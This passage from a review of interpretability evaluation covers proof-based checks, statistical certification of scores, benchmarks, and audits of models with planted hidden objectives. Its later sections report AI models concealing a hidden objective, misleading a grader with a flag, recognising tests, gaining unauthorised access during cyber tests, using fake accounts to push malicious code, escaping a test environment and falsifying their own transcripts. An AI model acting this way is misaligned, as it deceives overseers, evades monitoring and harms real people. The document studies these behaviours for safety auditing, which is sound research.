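They also found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices in these networks shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the simplest case there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and together the neurons compute

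score(z) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU( aᵀ(b − b′) ), over all pairs b, b′

where a is a fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹ is the rearrangement that moves nothing, and the first factor becomes bᵀb′. The minus sign turns this into a penalty, which would be greatest for pairs in which b and b′ are the same vector. But for those pairs the ReLU factor is zero, so the right answer escapes its largest penalties.

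Both earlier accounts described the individual neurons correctly. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has the form they describe if and only if it has both of the properties found earlier. The earlier accounts lacked a full explanation of how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The first family needs at least 25 neurons, while the second needs at least 100.

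Lan and colleagues attribute this dispute to inconsistent methods and use it to argue for auditing standards. Shared methods might have revealed the conflict sooner, but the larger problem seems to be that each group's tests could not detect what its own explanation left out.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore judged the explanations by a different standard, which was whether an explanation helps to prove that the network is accurate:

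1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the idealised network's lead, the amount by which its score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the departure. The real network must be right on all of them.

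A false explanation cannot inflate the result, because step 3 uses the real weights. The table shows the results for 100 networks.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Proof from the new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit their explanation, for example because the vector a varied between neurons. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, although the neurons in every network had both of the properties found earlier.

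A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because the steps that turn the explanation into a proof may be too conservative. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but so far high guarantees come from networks with one hidden layer and a list of inputs short enough to check in full.

### How many interventions a score needs

A score can also mislead because it comes from a limited number of runs. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a claim covers, and to use a score between 0 and 1. It estimates θ, the average score over all of these inputs and interventions, by treating each run on a randomly drawn input and intervention as one sample.

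If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample average θ̂ is wrong by more than ε:

P( |θ̂ − θ| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate the score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, set ε to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 0.05, then solve for n:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738

An estimate to within 0.01 would need 18,445 runs. The runs must be independent, so 738 patches on the same ten prompts would not be enough. If a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best, the 5% error allowance has to cover all of them. Dividing it equally among the heads raises the requirement from 738 to 1,732 runs per head.

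The formula does not hold if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good, because each look is another chance to be misled. CIF's simplest remedy gives the nth look an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), where δ is the total allowance. Their sum never exceeds δ, however long the experiment runs. This widens the interval to ±0.11 after 738 runs, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes about 4,170 runs.

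A second version of CIF usually needs far fewer runs, typically 10 to 30 times fewer in Asiaee's experiments. For every possible value m of the true average, it simulates a gambler who bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so CIF rules out any m for which this happens. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values quickly.

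Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference that returned when a patch restored a circuit's activations in a corrupt prompt, clipped to between 0 and 1. The table shows how many runs it took, up to a limit of 2,000, to establish with 95% confidence that the average score exceeded a threshold.

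| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Runs to establish 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to establish 0.90, betting | Runs to establish 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

All five circuits pass at 0.95. The certificate is statistically sound for each, but it cannot show which one is the mechanism, since a circuit with three heads passes and so does one with thirteen. Capping the score at 1 also hides cases where a patch restores more than the original logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that IOI circuits often overshoot in this way when tested in isolation.

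The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. Asiaee compressed a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then tested how often the compressed and original networks agreed after matching swaps. The best compressed network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct for their swap probability, so a certificate that gives only one has to include that probability.

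CIF also lets evaluators concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. It gives those results less weight in the average, so the estimate still applies to the original population. Concentrating tests this way made certification slower in a small comparison, so it is mainly useful for finding failures.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from identifying a mechanism, and claims only that CIF can estimate a score. More runs narrow the interval around a score but do not make the score better evidence for one explanation over another.

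### Stating what the experiment assumes

Identifying a mechanism requires assumptions that the score does not test. Lin and Liu reviewed ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions. Six discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere, and four stated none. Three of the ten included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none had a test that Lin and Liu accepted as capable of falsifying its claim.

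Only one person coded these hand-picked papers, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. At least one code seems harsh. The IOI paper received no credit for a falsifying test, although Wang and colleagues searched for failures in their own circuit and reported large ones.

The abstract-based follow-up on 30 papers also found no dedicated section. Its two coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Either 19 or 26 papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu say their argument does not depend on these numbers, because a causal claim needs assumptions however many papers omit them. That seems right, and it is a better reason to adopt their rule than the review is.

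The rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

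For the IOI circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: the circuit contains every route by which the model performs the task, patching does not activate parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. A reader could check the first by removing sets of heads together and the second by measuring divergence. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections that list assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from a checklist completed as a formality.

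## Audits with a planted answer and audits of released models

An explanation of a model is hard to judge when nobody knows the right one. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a circuit or a hidden behaviour into a model and checking whether an interpretability method finds it.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests competing methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. The four tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions. Four of the five models are ordinary language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth to perform IOI with a circuit they had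 specified, so they could check the methods' answers against that circuit.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the connections that matter most for a task. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

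f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Two scores then summarise f over all circuit sizes, where k is the share of connections in the circuit C_k:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR means the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model, which also requires finding the components that hurt performance. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 when they include up to half of the model's connections and 1.2 when they include more. Its CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly at every size, but its CMD is 0.2 instead of 0. Because both metrics combine results from many circuit sizes, they don't depend on a single faithfulness threshold.

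Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best in this track. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, while mask optimisation learns which connections to keep. However, only the specially trained model has a known circuit, so a high score on the other four shows only that a circuit is faithful.

In the variable track, a method has to find where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried one in 12 + 9. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. DAS had an advantage because it learns from swaps between inputs, and the benchmark scores methods on such swaps. The comparison between autoencoder features and neurons is fairer, since neither is fitted to the proposed algorithm. The private IOI test set contains names and objects absent from the public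 data, which should reveal maps that work only for familiar names. It offers less protection against parasite features, like the one Sutter, Yao and colleagues constructed for the carry in Llama.

### Finding a hidden objective

MIB specifies the behaviour each method must explain, but an auditor often has to discover the behaviour first. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The exercise does not show how much access to the model's internals contributed, because only one team worked without it and the successful teams also had the training data.

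In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model has learned that its odd behaviours exploit errors in reward models, not just by noticing a behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes.

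Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues gave the auditing task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the autoencoder's training data lacked the fictitious documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text.

### Turning activations into text

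Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when ‖h − ĥ‖² is small, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

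The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair on it from the start, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would hypothetically be "thinking" at a given point in a text. The descriptions could sound like a model's thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned from such summaries.

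The two models might also have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false claims, and further training did not make these rarer. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA mentioned a chronicle that the text did not name. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. But the researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the input text. The patterns may not hold for claims about what the model intends or believes, which matter most in an audit.

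### What the NLA added to the audit

For the hidden-objective test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the fictitious documents. They then asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to investigate the model with different sets of tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
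|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| First stage only, which includes the fictitious documents | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA descriptions of the response, which identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, so evidence from inside the model was more useful for diagnosis than for detection.

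Two of the researchers' choices helped the NLA. They changed an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rubric gave such evidence too little credit, but it makes comparison with earlier success rates harder. They also placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so the choice of layer mattered, and an auditor who did not already know what to look for would not know which layer to choose.

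### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, audited models without training an autoencoder. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so they described each neuron both by the passages that activate it and by what it contributes to the output. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

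They tried this on models with three kinds of planted behaviour: backdoors, which a trigger in the prompt activates; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes much broader misbehaviour; and subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, which take little compute and do not use the model's internals, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

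Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, some through something resembling a backdoor. A developer who saw only the lower test scores might have certified that the knowledge was gone. This is a good use of internal evidence, because refuting a claim that knowledge is absent doesn't require explaining the whole model.

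### Why a planted behaviour may be easier to find

The audited model's training data included documents describing the reward-model objective, and the NLA sometimes named the fictitious study. A model that learned to flatter its graders during ordinary training might not have a name for this behaviour. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have inherited knowledge of the documents even though its own training data omitted them. Auditors can also start an NLA from a copy of a released model, but this helps only if that model has learned a comparable description of its behaviour.

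Comparing neurons requires a version of the model from before the behaviour was planted. If a behaviour develops gradually over the whole of training, there may be no clean version. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger that the model cannot name but other techniques can detect.

In every run of the NLA experiment, the agent investigated a model that had a hidden objective. The success rate therefore does not measure how often the same agent would report a hidden objective in a model without one. An auditor needs this false positive rate to interpret a positive finding about a released model, and measuring it requires testing the agent on models without a planted objective.

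A success on these tests shows that a method can find a behaviour planted in that particular way. It doesn't give a detection rate for behaviours that arise naturally, because nobody has a representative sample of those with known answers. A failure is more informative, because if a method misses an objective that researchers deliberately trained into a model, finding nothing in a released model gives little reassurance.

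### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and later in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. These audits had no planted answer to check against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to look for other evidence that the descriptions were right.

| Behaviour | What the NLA descriptions suggested | Intervention on activations | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
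| An early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | The model had decided early on that the user was not a native English speaker | None reported | Faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool returned 492 | The model had already calculated 491 and relied on that | None reported | Attribution graph |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and set a flag that denied it | The model meant the flag to mislead a grader | Only in a simpler test of Opus 4.6 | None reported |
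| Opus 4.6 took a safety test without mentioning that it was one | The model often recognised the test | Steering changed how often the descriptions mentioned testing | More realistic prompts reduced the mentions |

The language case is the most convincing. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian example, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers in the original language. They then found such data, so the explanation no longer depends on every detail of the NLA's descriptions being right. Retraining without the faulty examples would be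 a stronger test of the cause.

In the arithmetic example, the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an output, also indicated that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but the conclusion about deception rests almost entirely on when certain words appeared in the NLA's descriptions, which is much weaker evidence.

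In the simpler test behind the third row, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random vectors had less effect. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is fairly good evidence that the direction carries information about the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. The experiment also does not establish what Mythos Preview meant by its flag.

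### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results provide little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so by applying an NLA to 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

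This measure classed 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as a noise level of about 5%. The rate was higher on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

Such a count is sensitive to rare errors. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of the transcripts. The sample is also small, and two out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Evaluations with rates only slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use.

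Changes in the rate between conditions are better evidence than the absolute rates. When the researchers steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. These results support the claim that the NLA can detect some unspoken test awareness, but they don't show how common it is, and the researchers use the measure only for comparisons. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing.

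To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, an experimenter has to suppress that awareness and see whether the model behaves differently, because even a perfect measure of awareness would not show its effect. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved more often in some tests after Anthropic did this. If random changes of the same size do not have this effect, the increase is evidence that recognising the test had contributed to the good behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet. The experiment required only a direction that changed test awareness without damaging much else, not a circuit for test awareness.

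### Investigations of real incidents

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and investigators had to work out why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

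The incident count comes from transcripts, not activations. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents was a useful check on the search, but all four came from tests built by the same company, so it is weaker evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents.

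Explaining why the models acted is harder. In an interim statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Transcripts can show that a model had evidence that it was on the real internet and carried on anyway. Concluding that its stated reasons were rationalisations also requires knowing what actually drove the decision.

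In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. AISI's own report independently corroborates the behaviour, and both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested.

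The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. The models would behave well in either case, so repeating the test cannot show which explanation is right. Suppressing test awareness in the newer models would be more informative, especially if they then behaved worse.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR, working with Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model. The agents had looked into ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of those it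 evaluated. Transcripts can still be enough to detect an attack. OpenAI said its usual monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But investigators have more reason to examine a model's activations as well when the model may have edited the record of its reasoning.

### What two interpretability teams now aim for

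These audits used internal evidence to answer particular questions, and none required a complete account of the model. Two leading teams have shifted their research in the same direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress on tasks with clear outcomes. They advise researchers to begin with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop something more complex only if those fail.

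A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to investigate incidents like those above. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitoring their written reasoning less reliable. Lindsey cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra.

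The practical standard makes useless methods easier to identify, since researchers compare each method with simpler alternatives on a task that matters, but it is less suited to claims about mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA is itself a black box, that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the verbaliser may infer things the activation does not contain. An auditor can accept these limitations when a description leads to faulty training data that anyone can inspect, but they are more serious when the description is the only evidence of what a model intended.

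The same difference affects how complete the tools have to be. A summary of a 2025 interview by Wiblin suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be good enough when combined with other techniques. A tool that did this would be very good for generating hypotheses, but it would be adequate for certifying that a dangerous objective is absent only if the auditor had reason to think the tool had not missed that objective.

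## Scales for grading interpretability claims

An auditor who accepts one finding as a hypothesis and another as grounds for a certificate is using a scale of evidence, even if the scale is unwritten. One of the most detailed written scales is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for grading claims that a component carries out some computation in a model. Its overview is dated 16 May 2026. The framework lists no author, institution or accompanying paper, so its authority depends entirely on its arguments.

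### Five tiers

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines each tier by the minimum evidence a claim needs to enter it. A claim must also meet the requirements of every lower tier.

| Tier | Least evidence | Example in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A clearly defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and one measurement | Probe results and feature labels |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random control of the same size, and the effect is large enough to matter | The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit |
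| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour with little help from the rest of the model; unrelated behaviours change much less; the result survives changes to at least two of the prompts, ablation method and random seed; the main figure has a confidence interval and a published figure to compare it with | Copy suppression (heads that stop the model from repeating a token) |
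| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find overlapping components; the mechanism appears on two new kinds of prompt or in two model sizes; different methods confirm at least two of three or more predictions | Induction heads (heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text) |
| 5. Validated within scope | Researchers know what every component does, confirm a new numerical prediction and test where the mechanism stops working | Modular addition in a toy transformer |

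A probe or similarity score alone leaves a claim in the first tier, however high the score, because neither involves an intervention.

The framework also assesses each claim for five kinds of validity. These are whether the claim is well defined (construct), whether the measurements are reliable (measurement), whether the experiment establishes a cause (internal), whether the result holds elsewhere (external), and whether the description fits the evidence (interpretive). Each kind sets a ceiling c, and the lowest ceiling limits the claim:

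highest possible tier = min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅)

If four ceilings are at tier 4 and measurement is at tier 1, the claim stays in tier 1, although the average would be 3.4. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives an example that supports this weakest-link rule. An interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 is weak evidence of a cause if random vectors score 0.44.

Two verdicts are not part of the progression. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence E is about equally likely under two competing explanations:

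P(E | H₁) ≈ P(E | H₂)

The framework's example is a circuit that completes Python documentation. The circuit may track which variable is which or copy from a fixed position, and the existing patching results fit both explanations. A claim is disconfirmed if a prediction fails, if the effect turns out to be an artefact of the measurement, or if researchers cannot distinguish the claimed mechanism from another one, as when a supposed gender-bias circuit may be the same as the circuit for ordinary knowledge about gender. Disconfirmed is not a lower grade than proposed, because it means there is evidence against the claim rather than just a lack of causal evidence, which is what proposed means.

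### Disagreements within the framework

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* lists the tiers in the same order as the table, but *The Five Validity Types*, from the same source, places "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and says a triangulated claim may still have unresolved measurement problems. The table's order is more sensible. If nobody has checked that a component is specific to a behaviour, two methods may agree on it only because many behaviours pass through it.

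The pages also differ on the top tier. According to *The Five Validity Types*, no published paper has reached it, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places two results there. One is the modular addition network, and the other is a theory, tested in toy models, of how networks store more features than they have neurons. *Case Studies* also puts copy suppression in tier 2, while *Verdicts* uses it as an example of tier 3. A grade from this framework is therefore ambiguous unless the grader cites the page that defines it.

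### One claim carried up the tiers

Suppose a team claims that a feature F in a language model represents awareness of being tested and makes the model behave better. The model takes unauthorised actions in 2% of tests and 12% of ordinary tasks. (The claim and all its figures are invented.)

To reach tier 1, the team writes down a prediction, such as that F will separate tests from ordinary tasks with an AUROC above 0.9. It then records F's activation on transcripts matched for topic and length. The claim fails at this tier if F is just as active on ordinary requests formatted like exam questions, because F would then be detecting the format.

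For tier 2, the team removes F during tests. Unauthorised actions rise from 2% to 9%, while removing a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount raises them only to 3%. If removing the random direction had raised them as much as removing F, the claim would have stayed in tier 1. If removing F had changed nothing, the team would have had to check for backup copies of the information before concluding that the model does not use it.

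Tier 3 requires sufficiency. For a circuit, researchers can test this by ablating everything else, but a model reduced to the single direction F could not write a sentence. The team therefore uses a weaker check and adds F during ordinary tasks, at the strength it normally has in tests. Unauthorised actions fall from 12% to 4%, a drop of 8 percentage points. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Choose an Instrument* requires the effect on the target behaviour to be at least twice the effect on other behaviours, so refusals of harmless requests, for example, may rise by at most 4 points. A larger rise would keep the claim from reaching tier 3, because it would suggest that F represents general caution. The team also repeats the experiment with other prompts and another ablation method.

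For tier 4, the team looks for the attention heads through which F affects behaviour in two ways, by patching and by finding heads whose weights read the direction of F. Mechanistic Validity's *Layers Overview* gives more credit to agreement between such different methods because they tend to fail for different reasons. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of heads that both methods found divided by the number that either found. If each method finds 20 heads and 14 are the same, the index is 14/26, or 0.54, just above the 0.5 that the framework counts as strong agreement. With 10 in common, the index would be 0.33 and the claim would stay in tier 3. The claim would also stay in tier 3 if F had no effect in tests designed by other teams or in a second model size. This step may be hard to pass, because Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* reports an index of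 about zero in the framework's own comparison of two methods.

Tier 5 requires an account of what activates F and what each of those heads does with it. The team also has to predict a new figure, for example that halving F during tests will raise unauthorised actions to 5%. A result of 9%, or a head with no known function, would keep the claim from reaching tier 5. The framework also requires the mechanism to fail just outside its stated scope, which is odd. If the team limits its claim to English and the effect also appears in French, the claim is still correct, though narrower than necessary.

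F could pass the first three tiers and still have the wrong label. During a test, the model may represent both that it is being tested and that someone is watching, so F might correspond to either. To find out which, the team could tell the model during ordinary work that a person is monitoring it. If F becomes active and behaviour improves, F probably represents being watched. Until someone runs this experiment, the causal results are still valid, but they don't settle what F represents.

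### Three other schemes

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues compare the level of a claim (association, intervention or counterfactual) with the level of its evidence. In their scheme, the first experiment on F supports a claim about an association, and removing or adding F supports a claim about an intervention. They also ask which explanations fit the evidence equally well, since evidence at the right level may still fit several. How many of these a researcher must rule out depends on the intended use. For example, editing a single fact requires identifying features more exactly than classifying inputs into two groups does.

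Their scheme ends with a seven-item checklist covering the quantity measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, whether the two levels match, the alternatives not ruled out, the variations tested, and the limits of the claim. But the checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, while the codebook for their survey of papers puts "encodes" at the highest level. A researcher who writes "encodes" after training a probe would therefore pass the checklist, but the same sentence would be coded in the survey as overstated by two levels.

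The Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure puts more weight on prediction. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, describes three stages:

1. Predict: register a prediction and its threshold before generating the test data, then test it on new models.
2. Intervene: change the weights or fix activations at chosen values, with controls and several strengths of intervention.
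3. Validate: check that the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied this to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The claim was about dimensions of their internal state that do not vary with the input. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. For the claimed mechanism, predictions about 300 new networks had an AUROC of 0.97, the intervention had the expected effect in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

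The rejections are good evidence that the procedure can stop a weak claim, which a scale that only collects supporting results might not do. However, the procedure applies to claims about a population of networks, and nobody can train 300 copies of a frontier model for an audit. An auditor could register predictions about new prompts instead, but the results would apply only to the model being audited.

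Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for revising grades, which has no users yet. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms there, and debate guidelines that anyone could challenge. A dependency graph would link each claim to the particular plots, assumptions and earlier claims behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. For example, if researchers came to doubt mean ablation, the system could flag every circuit claim that relied on it. In one illustration, software weighs the evidence that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts and assigns a letter from A to E, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60. Lan and colleagues intend such scores as suggestions for people to check.

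### What the schemes borrow from medicine

Mechanistic Validity and Lan et al. both cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. GRADE lowers a rating if studies disagree, address a somewhat different question, give imprecise estimates or suffer from publication bias. Mechanistic Validity borrows the idea of a few named grades with stated reasons for moving between them.

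The framework's other medical source is statistician Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 list of nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Several have counterparts in the framework. For example, a biological gradient, where a larger dose has a larger effect, corresponds to steering a model at seven or more strengths. The framework includes the caveat that Hill did not intend the list as a checklist.

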